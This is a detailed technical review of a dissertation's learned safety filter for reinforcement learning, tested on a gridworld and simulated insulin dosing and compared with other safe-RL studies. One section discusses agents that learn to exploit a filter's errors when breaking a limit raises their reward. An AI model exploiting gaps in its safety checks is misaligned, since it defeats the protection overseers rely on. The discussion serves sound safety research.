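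The second test is more informative about such an agent. Fiorino trained an agent with REINFORCE for 2,000 episodes, or 35,215 steps. It learned an eight-step route and never entered a trap. The same calculation can't give a strict bound here, because the policy kept changing and the episodes weren't independent samples from a single policy. Fiorino expects an unfiltered agent would have entered traps many times, perhaps thousands, but he reports no unfiltered run on the grid. Since a trap ends the episode, 2,000 episodes could include at most 2,000 trap entries.

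Fiorino also trained the same algorithm on the recordings alone, without letting it act on the grid. The resulting policy took 17 steps to reach the goal. He explains that the recordings lack some of the moves on the shortest route and contain no moves at all for some cells and time steps. The agent whose moves were filtered still found an eight-step route, so the filter must have permitted all eight moves. If some of them were missing from the recordings, the transformer had correctly generalised to safe moves that nobody had demonstrated.

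The gap between 17 and 8 steps probably overstates what the recordings lack, though. REINFORCE is an on-policy algorithm and, unlike Q-learning, can't easily combine parts of different recordings. An offline version of Q-learning might have found a shorter route in the same data.

### One simulated adolescent

For the second experiment, Fiorino used simglucose, an open-source Python version of the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator. Simglucose contains 30 virtual patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the original simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of insulin treatments, but Xie (2018), who wrote simglucose, describes it in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose* as intended for research only.

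Fiorino chose one of them, adolescent number 2, because he considers it the most unstable patient in the simulator and therefore the hardest test. He cites Xie's software for this claim. The software's documentation uses the same patient in its example code but doesn't compare the patients' stability.

Every three minutes, the agent receives a glucose reading and chooses one of 15 infusion rates between 0 and 0.070 units of insulin per minute. An episode has 361 steps, about 18 hours. Readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL count as safe, and readings from 90 to 150, which earn the highest reward, count as optimal. Holding the rate constant at either zero or the maximum doesn't keep this patient safe, so the agent has to adjust the dose.

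Each of the 900 recordings used to train the filter covers about 18 hours, with every reading in the safe range. The next table shows how often readings left that range when Fiorino used the filter.

| Setting | Steps | Unsafe readings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted doses | 3,610,000 | 28,501 | 0.8% |
| PPO agent in training, with the filter | 1,083,000 | 10,152 | 0.9% |
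| PPO agent in training, without the filter | 1,083,000 | 245,859 | 22.7% |

The filter prevented about 96% of the unsafe readings in training. The patient spent about ten minutes of every 18 hours outside the safe range with the filter, compared with about four hours without it. This is the strongest evidence in the dissertation that a model trained only on safe recordings can protect an agent while it learns.

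Both training runs lasted 1,083,000 steps, which equals 3,000 full episodes or more than six years of one patient's life. Even with the filter, the unsafe readings add up to about three weeks. Fiorino sees strong potential for training agents directly in the real world, but a real patient would need an agent that learns from far less experience.

The totals also combine different harms. A reading of 181 counts the same as a reading of 45, although low glucose is more acutely dangerous and Fiorino's reward penalises it more heavily. He does not say how the unsafe readings were distributed across runs. The 28,501 in the random test could all come from 79 runs in which the patient was out of range almost the whole time, or from brief periods out of range in most of the 10,000 runs.

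Choosing doses at random is a fairly weak test of the filter in this task. Insulin acts slowly, so its effect depends roughly on the total dose over an hour or more, and in 20 random choices, high and low doses mostly cancel out. A learning agent can pick the highest permitted dose 20 times in a row, which exposes the patient to any error at the upper edge of the permitted set. This may be why the learning agent had slightly more unsafe readings than the random one. A stronger test would run one agent that always takes the highest permitted dose and another that always takes the lowest.

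### What the agent learned

After training, Fiorino removed the filter and ran the agent for 100 episodes. Glucose readings were in the safe range 99.5% of the time and in the optimal range 84.9% of the time, and averaged 134.3 mg/dL. An agent that still relied on the filter would have done much worse. The earlier discussion of masking gives several reasons why this agent may not have needed it.

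For comparison, Fiorino trained PPO on the 900 recordings alone. That policy spent 88.3% of the time in the safe range and 42.9% in the optimal range. He concludes that the recordings, used this naively, don't contain enough information for an optimal policy.

The random test shows that the 900 recordings contain nearly all the information needed for safety. The Safety Transformer learned from the same recordings as offline PPO, and choosing at random among the doses it permits kept glucose in range 99.2% of the time, far more than offline PPO did. Offline PPO may have done badly because its agent, unlike the transformer, receives only the latest reading, or because PPO is an on-policy algorithm. A method designed for fixed datasets would have been a stronger baseline.

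It is hard to tell how the filter affected the agent's final performance in the insulin task, because Fiorino doesn't report how well the unfiltered PPO agent controlled glucose after training, and nobody knows the best possible score. He concludes that the filter preserves performance, but he can show this only on the grid, where no route is shorter than eight steps. In the insulin task, the filter would have lowered the time spent in the optimal range by ten percentage points if the unfiltered agent reached 95%, but raised it if that agent reached only 70%.

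He also doesn't report how much time the random agent spent in the optimal range. That figure would show how much of the 84.9% came from learning and how much from choosing only permitted doses.

Each result comes from a single reported training run. Reinforcement learning results often vary with the random seed, and one run can't show by how much, even over 1,083,000 steps. The difference between 22.7% and 0.9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences, such as the one between 99.2% and 99.5%, could be.

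### A written range behind the recordings

The insulin experiment used a limit that was already written down, although the dissertation presents the method as a way to learn limits that nobody has written down. Fiorino used the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL to select the training recordings, define the penalties in the agent's reward, and identify unsafe readings in his results. The constraint was implicit only for the filter, which never received the range.

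The filter still had to learn from the recordings which doses lead to unsafe readings, without any examples of a dose that went wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that safe trajectories can replace a model of the patient, but it doesn't test whether they can replace the written limit. Testing that would require recordings from people who respect a limit they can't state, like the careful driver near an unsteady cyclist.

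Fiorino compares his agent only with unprotected PPO and offline PPO, so his results don't show whether the filter beats other safe learning methods. A Lagrangian method, for example, could have used the same written range.

The recordings also differ from a hospital's. They come from the simulator, and Fiorino doesn't say who or what chose the doses. He took care to include a wide range of safe readings. Clinicians would have less reason to, because they usually aim for the middle of the range. The usual clinical goal is to keep a patient in range for at least 70% of the day, so 18 hours without a reading outside it would be rare for many real patients. A hospital might find 900 such stretches only among the patients who are easiest to treat.

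### Two very small meals

The patient eats twice in each episode, at hours 7 and 13. Fiorino lists the meal sizes as 0.2 and 0.5 but gives no unit. In Xie's examples for the same simulator, meal sizes range from 10 to 80, evidently in grams of carbohydrate. If Fiorino passed his values to the simulator unchanged, the patient ate less than a gram of carbohydrate all day. His program may have rescaled them, but if it didn't, the experiment left out the main difficulty of insulin dosing, which is that glucose rises quickly after a real meal and insulin takes time to lower it.

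The meals always come at the same times, whatever their size. The filter receives the position of each reading in the sequence, so it can learn that something happens around steps 140 and 260, just as it can learn the schedule of the trap on the grid. If a patient ate lunch two hours late, the timing it learned would be wrong. The randomness in the experiment comes from sources such as the starting glucose level and sensor noise, which are much smaller disturbances than an unexpected meal.

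Results from one patient may not carry over to another. In *A Safety Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Technique for Automated Insulin Delivery*, Lops, Manfredi and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with a mask that blocks invalid insulin doses. The agents kept blood glucose in range 96.4% of the time for an adult and 96.9% for an adolescent, but only 54.4% for a child.

Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, show that results from one patient can suggest the wrong ranking of methods. Using simglucose with meals that varied by up to an hour and 20 grams, they compared an ordinary algorithm, TD3, with two safe ones. One safe method uses Lagrange multipliers, and the other penalises the agent for approaching the limits too fast at any step. On a single adult, TD3 kept glucose between 90 and 140 mg/dL 43.8% of the time, compared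 with 50.7% and 54.7% for the safe methods. Over all ten adults, TD3 was slightly ahead, with 42.7% compared with 39.0% and 40.1%.

The results for the single adult also show why it matters to count low readings separately. All three methods kept this patient's glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 89% to 90% of the time, but it fell below 70 for 6.4% of the time under TD3 and never under the two safe methods.

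### A shield for unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested safe learning algorithms on unfamiliar patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They built their own simulator of type 1 and type 2 diabetes, in which the agent recommends meals and boluses (insulin doses given all at once). They trained eight algorithms on one patient from each age group and type of diabetes, then tested the policies on the nine others. Training episodes lasted one day and tests lasted seven.

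Seven of the eight algorithms kept their training patients' blood glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time. On unfamiliar patients, their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth algorithm failed to control glucose in either group. The seven had all trained with an explicit safety cost, so having the right constraint in training didn't make them safe for patients who respond differently to insulin.

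Kwon and colleagues then added a shield at test time. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network reads the patient's recent history and produces several possible courses of glucose.
2. The program finds the weighted combination of these courses that best fits the patient's own data. This adapts the forecast to the patient without retraining the network.
3. For each of the policy's most probable boluses, paired with each possible meal, the program forecasts glucose over the next hours.
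4. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180, the program makes that action less probable.

If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks all insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, it turns off the forecasts because small amounts of noise in that range led to repeated unnecessary corrections.

The limit of 80 mg/dL is 10 above the clinical limit of 70, which leaves a margin for forecast error. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose level by more than 10 mg/dL. If the forecast for an action stays at or above 80, then the true level stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

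The value of this guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Their average error was 2.8 mg/dL on held-out data, but on unfamiliar patients with type 1 diabetes it rose to 12.8 for adults, 16.3 for adolescents and 30.0 for children, so the margin of 10 may often be too small. Adapting the forecast to the patient reduced these errors by only 2% to 4%. The agent can also still choose a risky action, because the shield only lowers the probability of one.

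The shield helped most of the policies. The next table shows results for two of the algorithms on type 1 patients. It also includes results for a simpler shield that follows fixed rules about current glucose and the amount of insulin still active.

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
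| CPO | Forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events than the forecasts did, but they often caused high glucose by withholding too much insulin. The forecasts balanced the two risks better. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the forecasts raised time in range by 13.5 percentage points with CPO and 14.2 with PPO-Lagrangian. They couldn't correct a bad policy, because the shield chooses only among actions that are already likely under the policy.

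The shield of Kwon and colleagues protects new patients after training but did nothing to prevent harm while the policies were learning, whereas Fiorino's filter protects the patient during training and is removed for the final test. The shield also relies on written limits and a forecasting model, both of which the Safety Transformer is meant to replace.

### A gate that allows for its own errors

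Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, also check each dose with a forecast, but they adjust the check for the forecasts' typical error. Their controller, TSODE, first proposes a bolus between 0 and 3 units, using a record of how well each dose has worked at each combination of glucose level and trend. During learning, it draws a plausible value for each dose from this record and proposes the dose with the highest value. The values of rarely tried doses are more uncertain, so TSODE sometimes draws the highest value for one of them and proposes it again.

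A neural network then forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes. The gate accepts the dose only if, with high probability, the average forecast stays above a lower limit and glucose doesn't fall too fast. It judges this probability using conformal calibration, which measures the network's errors on earlier data and finds a margin that most of them don't exceed. For example, if 95% of past forecasts were at most 15 mg/dL too high, the program would subtract 15 mg/dL from each new forecast before checking it. If a dose fails the check, the program searches for the largest lower dose that passes, and gives no insulin if it finds none. When glucose is high and still rising, the program skips the forecast check. Fixed rules always limit the final dose.

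The researchers tested TSODE on virtual adults who ate four meals a day at fixed times, each with 15 to 70 grams of carbohydrate. After TSODE had learned for 30 days, they measured its performance over 14 days. On average over six adults, glucose was in range 83.8% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 8.8% of the time. With a standard feedback controller, the figures were 77.6% and 21.8%. The 87.9% in the abstract is TSODE's average time in range for the three adults whose results appear separately. The gate reduced low glucose considerably, but 8.8% is still more than two hours a day. One possible reason is that a dose can pass a 30-minute check and keep lowering glucose afterwards.

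Liu, Zhang and Zhou also trained TSODE on two adults and tested it on a third. With TSODE, the third patient's glucose was in range 88.9% of the time and below 70 for 3.8% of the time. With the standard controller, the same patient's time in range was about the same, at 89.3%, but time below 70 was higher, at 10.0%.

Another way to protect a patient early in training is to have a rule-based teacher choose the doses. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) does this during a warm-up period, and the agent learns from the results. Fixed rules also stop insulin when glucose is clearly too low or falling. The teacher requires someone to write a reasonable dosing policy first, whereas Fiorino's filter needs only recordings of one.

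### Why the scores aren't comparable

Fiorino's score of 99.5% is much higher than those in the other studies, which probably reflects differences in the tasks more than in the methods.

| Study | Patients tested | Meals | What the agent controls | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiorino | One adolescent, also used in training | Two, at fixed times, listed as 0.2 and 0.5 | Insulin infusion | 99.5% |
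| Baldisseri and colleagues | One adult | Random times and sizes | Insulin infusion | 89.2% and 89.8% |
| Liu, Zhang and Zhou | Six adults | Four a day, 15 to 70 g, at fixed times | Insulin boluses | 83.8% |
| Kwon and colleagues, type 1 | Nine unfamiliar patients in each age group | A new schedule for each episode | Insulin boluses and meals | 73% to 86%, excluding the algorithm that failed in training |

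Kwon and colleagues also deliberately made glucose harder to control. They doubled the speed at which their type 1 patients absorb carbohydrates and changed other settings to make glucose swing more sharply. However, their agent can recommend food when glucose is low, while Fiorino's can only stop the insulin. Their averages cover seven days, compared with 18 hours in Fiorino's tests, which gives errors more time to build up.

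Fiorino's random test also suggests that his task was easy. An agent that chose at random among the permitted doses, didn't know about upcoming meals and couldn't give a larger dose at mealtimes kept glucose in range 99.2% of the time. The listed meal sizes suggest this happened because the patient rarely faced a serious disturbance, rather than because the filter is extremely good.

The simulator Fiorino used could also be used to test the filter on other meals and patients, since it can generate random meals of ordinary size and includes nine other adolescents. If the filter, trained only on recordings of adolescent number 2, still prevented most unsafe readings for the other nine, that would be much stronger evidence than a high score on adolescent number 2. If it didn't, each new patient would need their own recordings before an agent could safely start to learn.

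## How the filter fails and what could bound its errors

The Safety Transformer can block a safe action (a false rejection) or permit an unsafe one (a false acceptance). False rejections may prevent the agent from reaching the best policy, and false acceptances can cause harm. Fiorino lists both risks among the limitations of his method and leaves bounding them to future research.

### Safe actions the filter blocks

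Fiorino gives an example of false rejection on his grid. If no recording ever entered cell (2,2), even while the moving trap was elsewhere, the model would treat the cell as unsafe at every step, and the agent would never enter it. Training longer wouldn't help, because the filter doesn't change while the agent learns, and an agent that never makes the blocked move can't discover that it is safe.

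On this grid, the error would keep the agent from taking the fastest route, which goes east from cell (2,3) at step 5. A shortest route only goes south and east, so the agent must have come from (2,2) or (1,3). To reach (1,3) in four moves, it would have to enter (0,2) at step 2 or (1,2) at step 3, and the moving trap occupies each of those cells at that step. The agent must therefore cross (2,2) at step 4, while the trap is one row above. If the filter blocks that cell, the agent needs at least nine steps instead of eight.

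Fiorino's claim that filtering doesn't reduce performance therefore depends on coverage. Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes a filter that permits every safe action, but in a deterministic task the agent loses no return if the filter permits every move along one of the best safe routes. In a random environment, the filter has to permit a best action in every situation the best policy might lead to. If it blocks a move on every best route, the agent's return stays below the optimum however long it trains.

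Nobody could record every safe trajectory. With about four safe moves per step, the grid has roughly $4^{24}$ safe trajectories, or 280 trillion, and Fiorino had recordings of 325. But a model can combine moves from different recordings, so the recordings may only need to cover the individual moves. The grid filter even permitted a shortest route that included moves missing from the recordings. The same generalisation could also make it permit an unrecorded move that is unsafe.

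### Lucky risks in the recordings

Fiorino selected the insulin recordings by how they turned out, so they can include risks that happened to end well.

Suppose clinicians use two doses equally often in some situation. One never causes harm, while the other leads to an unsafe reading 10% of the time. Out of 100 runs, 50 use the risky dose, and 5 of those are dropped from the training set because they fail. The risky dose then accounts for 45 of the remaining 95 runs, so its share falls only from 50% to 47%. A model that learns these shares gives the risky dose a score of 0.47, well above the threshold of 0.05, so the dose passes the filter. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the share would still be 47% after a million runs.

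A dose has to be much more dangerous before the filter blocks it. If the demonstrators use $n$ doses equally often, and one of them fails with probability $f$ while the others are safe, that dose scores

$$\frac{1-f}{n-f}.$$

The next table shows how often it must fail for its score to drop to 0.05.

| Doses in use | Failure rate needed to block the dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 79% |
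| 10 | 53% |
| 15 | 26% |

A designer who kept the discarded runs would see that 5 of the 50 risky runs had failed. Even the number of discarded runs would be useful, because if it is close to zero, the demonstrators can't have taken many serious risks. Fiorino doesn't report this number.

Judging by outcome also misses doses near the end of a recording. Insulin takes an hour or more to act fully, so a large dose in the last few minutes can't cause an unsafe reading before the recording stops. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard. Its safe demonstrations must not contain any state from which failure has become unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. An insulin filter could come closer to this standard if each recording ran for a few extra hours and the model trained only on the earlier doses.

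### How small errors add up

A filter that is nearly always right at each step can still fail often over a long run. If the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, then over $T$ steps

$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \le T\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the bound is 2.4% for a grid episode of 24 steps and 36% for an insulin episode of 361 steps. The bound holds even if errors tend to occur together. If the errors were independent, the probability over 361 steps would be 30%.

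To keep the bound below 1% for an insulin episode, the error rate must stay below about 1 in 36,000 per step. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 independent trials with no violations, by the same calculation used for the random test on the grid. Steps within one run aren't independent, so the number of steps needed is higher.

False rejections add up in the same way. If the filter has a 1% chance of blocking each move on an eight-step route, the chance that it blocks at least one move is at most 8%.

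### Agents that profit from a mistake

As on the grid, a random test can miss a mistake on a route that a trained agent always takes. The test underestimates the failure rate most when the mistake brings reward, because the agent then seeks it out. Suppose the delivery van's filter wrongly permits a weak bridge that saves six minutes, and a van that turns at random crosses it once in 729 trips. The random test would give a failure rate of 0.14%, but an agent rewarded for speed will cross the bridge on nearly every trip after discovering it.

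If the mistake instead lowers the agent's reward, the agent learns to avoid it. In Fiorino's insulin task, unsafe readings lower the reward. His result that a learning agent had only slightly more unsafe readings than a random one therefore doesn't show what an agent would do if breaking the limit raised its reward.

Direct experiments on this problem are hard to find. One could train two agents behind the same imperfect filter, one with a reward that conflicts with the safety limit and one without, and compare their violation rates with the rate from choosing actions at random. The more the first agent's rate exceeded the other two, the stronger the evidence would be that it was exploiting the filter's errors.

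*FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems, trains a policy through a learned filter and puts no safety term in the policy's reward. The paper proves a lemma about perfect filters but states that it gives no guarantee for the learned filter, which is only an approximation. Training through the filter lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions, and the policy could presumably adapt to its gaps as well, since no term in the reward penalizes this.

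### Histories unlike the training data

Glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL in all of Fiorino's insulin recordings. If a false acceptance lets it fall to 60, the filter has no recorded example of that state or of how a clinician would bring the patient back, yet it always permits at least one dose. This problem doesn't arise on the grid, because entering a trap ends the episode.

An agent can also reach unfamiliar histories without any mistake by combining permitted actions in ways no demonstrator did. One remedy is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues do this using only safe demonstrations. Their method trains a barrier function, which scores states, as follows:

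1. Train a network to imitate the demonstrators' actions.
2. Sample random actions in recorded states, and pick out those that the imitation network considers unlikely.
3. Use a learned model of the dynamics to predict where each unlikely action leads, and label that state unsafe.
4. Train the barrier function to be positive in recorded states and negative in the states labelled unsafe. Along the recorded moves, its value must not fall too fast.

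At run time, the filter corrects actions in the same way as other control barrier functions.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle and on a car driving down a corridor with sharp turns, both controlled from camera images. The controllers ignored safety, steering the robot straight toward its goal, even through the obstacle, and always driving the car straight ahead. One of the alternative filters permitted only actions to which the imitation network assigned a high enough probability, much like the Safety Transformer. Another permitted only actions for which several learned models predicted similar outcomes. The table shows the share of time spent in collision (or, for the robot, outside the room).

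| Filter | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Likely actions only, most lenient threshold | 35.6% | 21.9% |
| Likely actions only, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Model agreement, best threshold | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The barrier function also interfered less than the strictest likelihood filter, especially with the car. Castañeda and colleagues argue that likelihood models don't account for whether the system can remain in states like those in the data over time. An action can be common in the data and still bring the car too close to a wall.

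This result suggests that the Safety Transformer could have the same problem, but the comparison isn't exact. The likelihood filter received only the current state, whereas Fiorino's filter receives the history. The likelihood filter also chose from 200 randomly sampled actions and let the controller's original action through if none of them passed. The barrier function doesn't come with a guarantee either, because training enforces its conditions only at the sampled points.

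#### When a model imagines a safe outcome

Filters that look ahead depend on a model of the environment, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. The model predicted that a car entering that region would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

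To prevent this, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they count the predicted state as a failure. They then train the filter to act early enough to avoid both these states and the failures labelled in the data. In their simulated and real robot tasks, the filter prevented failures even though the data covered only some of the possible situations.

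Castañeda and colleagues' agreement filter also measured disagreement between models, but it hardly reduced collisions. It checked only one step at a time. A car may stay in familiar states until just before it hits a wall, and by then a warning is too late.

Other recent methods build similar caution into a barrier function learned from fixed data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara, 2025) trains the function to keep the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones, and reports better safety than existing methods with little effect on task performance. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, 2025) doesn't need a model of the dynamics and avoids evaluating the barrier function on actions outside the data.

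A more cautious filter rejects more safe actions. If it treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe, the agent can't go beyond what the demonstrators did, even where doing so would be safe.

### Demonstrations that went wrong

Real recordings may also contain mistakes that nobody noticed. If the Safety Transformer's scores reflect how often demonstrators take each action, its threshold gives some protection. The grid data has about 15 recorded moves for each cell and time step. An unsafe move recorded once would score about 0.07, below the threshold of 0.15, but one recorded three times would score 0.20 and pass. The insulin filter is more vulnerable, because a dangerous dose passes if it makes up more than 5% of the recorded choices in a situation.

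If some recordings are known to have failed, a method can learn from them instead of throwing them away. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, train a simulated racing car on runs that include failures. They don't know at which point a failed run became unsafe, so they label the states automatically:

- Every state in a successful run is safe.
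- A state in a failed run gets no label if it lies within the convex hull of nearby safe states, because it is probably safe too.
- The remaining states in failed runs are unsafe.

A network learns to predict these labels, and the driving policy learns to imitate the expert while avoiding states that the network predicts are unsafe. Using camera images and speed measurements, the policy completed 50 laps in a row, while ordinary imitation never completed more than 10. The policy averaged 5.7 seconds per lap, compared with 4.8 for the expert, who had access to the car's full state.

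The first labelling rule depends on Cao and colleagues' assumption that the system is deterministic. If a car got through a corner once, it can do so again from the same state with the same actions. With insulin, a patient may come through a dangerous situation by chance, so the rule would again face the problem of lucky risks.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use a small set of trajectories known to be bad and a large, unlabelled set of varying safety. They train a network to assign a cost between 0 and 1 to each action in each state. If $C(\tau)$ is a trajectory's total discounted cost, the network learns to make

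$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_{\text{bad}})}}{e^{C(\tau_{\text{bad}})} + e^{C(\tau_{\text{mixed}})}}$$

as large as possible for pairs of trajectories, one from each set. Actions that appear mainly in the bad trajectories therefore receive high costs. Some mixed trajectories are just as unsafe, but on average they are safer, which is enough for the comparison to work. A policy then learns to imitate the mixed set while keeping the learned cost low.

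On six simulated tasks, this policy was about as safe as one trained with the true rewards and costs. But Burnwal and colleagues found that safety depends on how well the bad trajectories cover the possible dangers. On one navigation task, results gradually worsened as they reduced the number of bad trajectories from 50 to 5.

### What calibrating the threshold could promise

Fiorino chose his thresholds by reasoning about ideal scores and adding a margin, and he suggests developing a statistical theory for this choice. One option is conformal prediction, which TSODE uses to allow for forecast errors. For each of $n$ safe recordings held back from training, this method takes the lowest score the model gives to any action the demonstrator took. It then sets $\tau$ to the $k$-th smallest of these $n$ scores, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the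 filter permits every action in a new recording from the same source, counting a score equal to $\tau$ as a pass. With 99 held-out recordings and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the fifth-smallest score.

This would limit false rejections, at least of actions that demonstrators take, but not false acceptances, because the held-out recordings contain no unsafe actions. A threshold of zero would satisfy the same guarantee while permitting every action. Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set their disagreement threshold, which similarly ensures that the filter usually recognises familiar transitions, but not that it detects unfamiliar ones.

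A designer with a set of known unsafe actions could choose $\tau$ so that the filter blocks, say, 95% of them. That would limit false acceptances, but only for unsafe actions like those in the set. An agent that learns with the filter in place keeps changing which situations it reaches and which actions it tries, so neither guarantee applies to it.

Adaptive conformal inference partly addresses this by adjusting the threshold during use. The threshold becomes stricter after an error and more lenient otherwise, which keeps the long-run error rate near a target even if conditions change. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines this technique with learned filters. But the method must observe errors before it can correct for them, and in insulin dosing each error could harm a patient.

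### What a guarantee costs

Stronger guarantees are possible when an agent starts with a cautious fallback policy that is already safe and learns a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that their algorithm, SOOPER, which uses both, keeps an agent's expected cost within a budget throughout learning.

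Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far in the episode and a pessimistic estimate of what is still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the fallback policy:

$$\Phi = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

The estimate $Q_c$ includes a penalty for uncertainty. If $\Phi$ is below the budget $d$, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6 (ignoring discounting). It may take an action if the estimated future cost is 3, but not if it is 5. The agent therefore only takes an action if it expects that it could switch to the fallback policy afterwards and stay within the budget.

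The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It relies on several assumptions:

- The agent can observe the cost.
- Small changes in the state or action have limited effects on the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designer knows these limits.
- The random noise follows a normal distribution or something similar.
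- The model's uncertainty estimates are reliable.
- The fallback policy is safe under every version of the dynamics that seems plausible at the start.

Even then, the guarantee applies to an average over possible runs, so individual violations can still occur. Discounting weakens it further for late harms. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 361 counts less than 3% as much as one at the start. Wendl and colleagues do not limit the probability of reaching particular states, which they leave to future work.

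The experiments replaced the idealised model with a set of neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates nobody has proved reliable. SOOPER still kept within its budget on all five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy. When trained on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres, it roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward without exceeding the budget during learning.

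For insulin, a standard treatment could serve as the fallback policy, and a glucose monitor could measure the cost. But a designer who can measure the cost has already written down what counts as unsafe, so SOOPER's guarantee doesn't extend to unstated limits. Demonstrations could still provide the fallback policy, since Wendl and colleagues list safe learning from demonstrations as one way to obtain it.

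### A filter that relaxes as it learns

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, address permanent false rejections by retraining the filter as the agent gathers experience. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no fallback policy. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a set of networks to predict the environment, and mark where their predictions are reliable.
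2. Train a filter in simulated runs of this model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions, while restricting the agent as little as possible.
3. Train the agent behind the filter, partly in the real environment, and add the new data to the dataset.

As the agent collects more data, the model becomes reliable in more places, and the next filter permits more. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole and move to a goal far from the initial data, the agent gradually reached the goal with at most one failure per training run. On this task and on a two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian.

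Step 2 also searches for the filter's mistakes. Many simulated runs start from states where an earlier run failed, and the actions come partly from the agent's latest policy with added noise. When Eisele and colleagues used ordinary starting states instead in the cart task, failures increased. Training the filter against the agent it restrains may therefore also reduce the risk that the agent exploits the filter's errors.

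With the filter, the algorithm earned less reward on both tasks than a similar one without any safety mechanism. The walker's performance also stopped improving early, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expanding the reliable region when the state has many dimensions. The filter's safety depends on how accurate the model is in the regions classified as reliable.

Retraining the Safety Transformer on the agent's own safe runs wouldn't have the same effect. The agent never takes a blocked action, so those runs contain no evidence that the action was safe. They would, however, include any risky actions that the filter wrongly permitted but that happened to turn out well. Dyna-SAuR can reconsider a blocked action because it has a model to predict the outcome and a definition of failure to judge whether that outcome is acceptable, while the Safety Transformer has neither.
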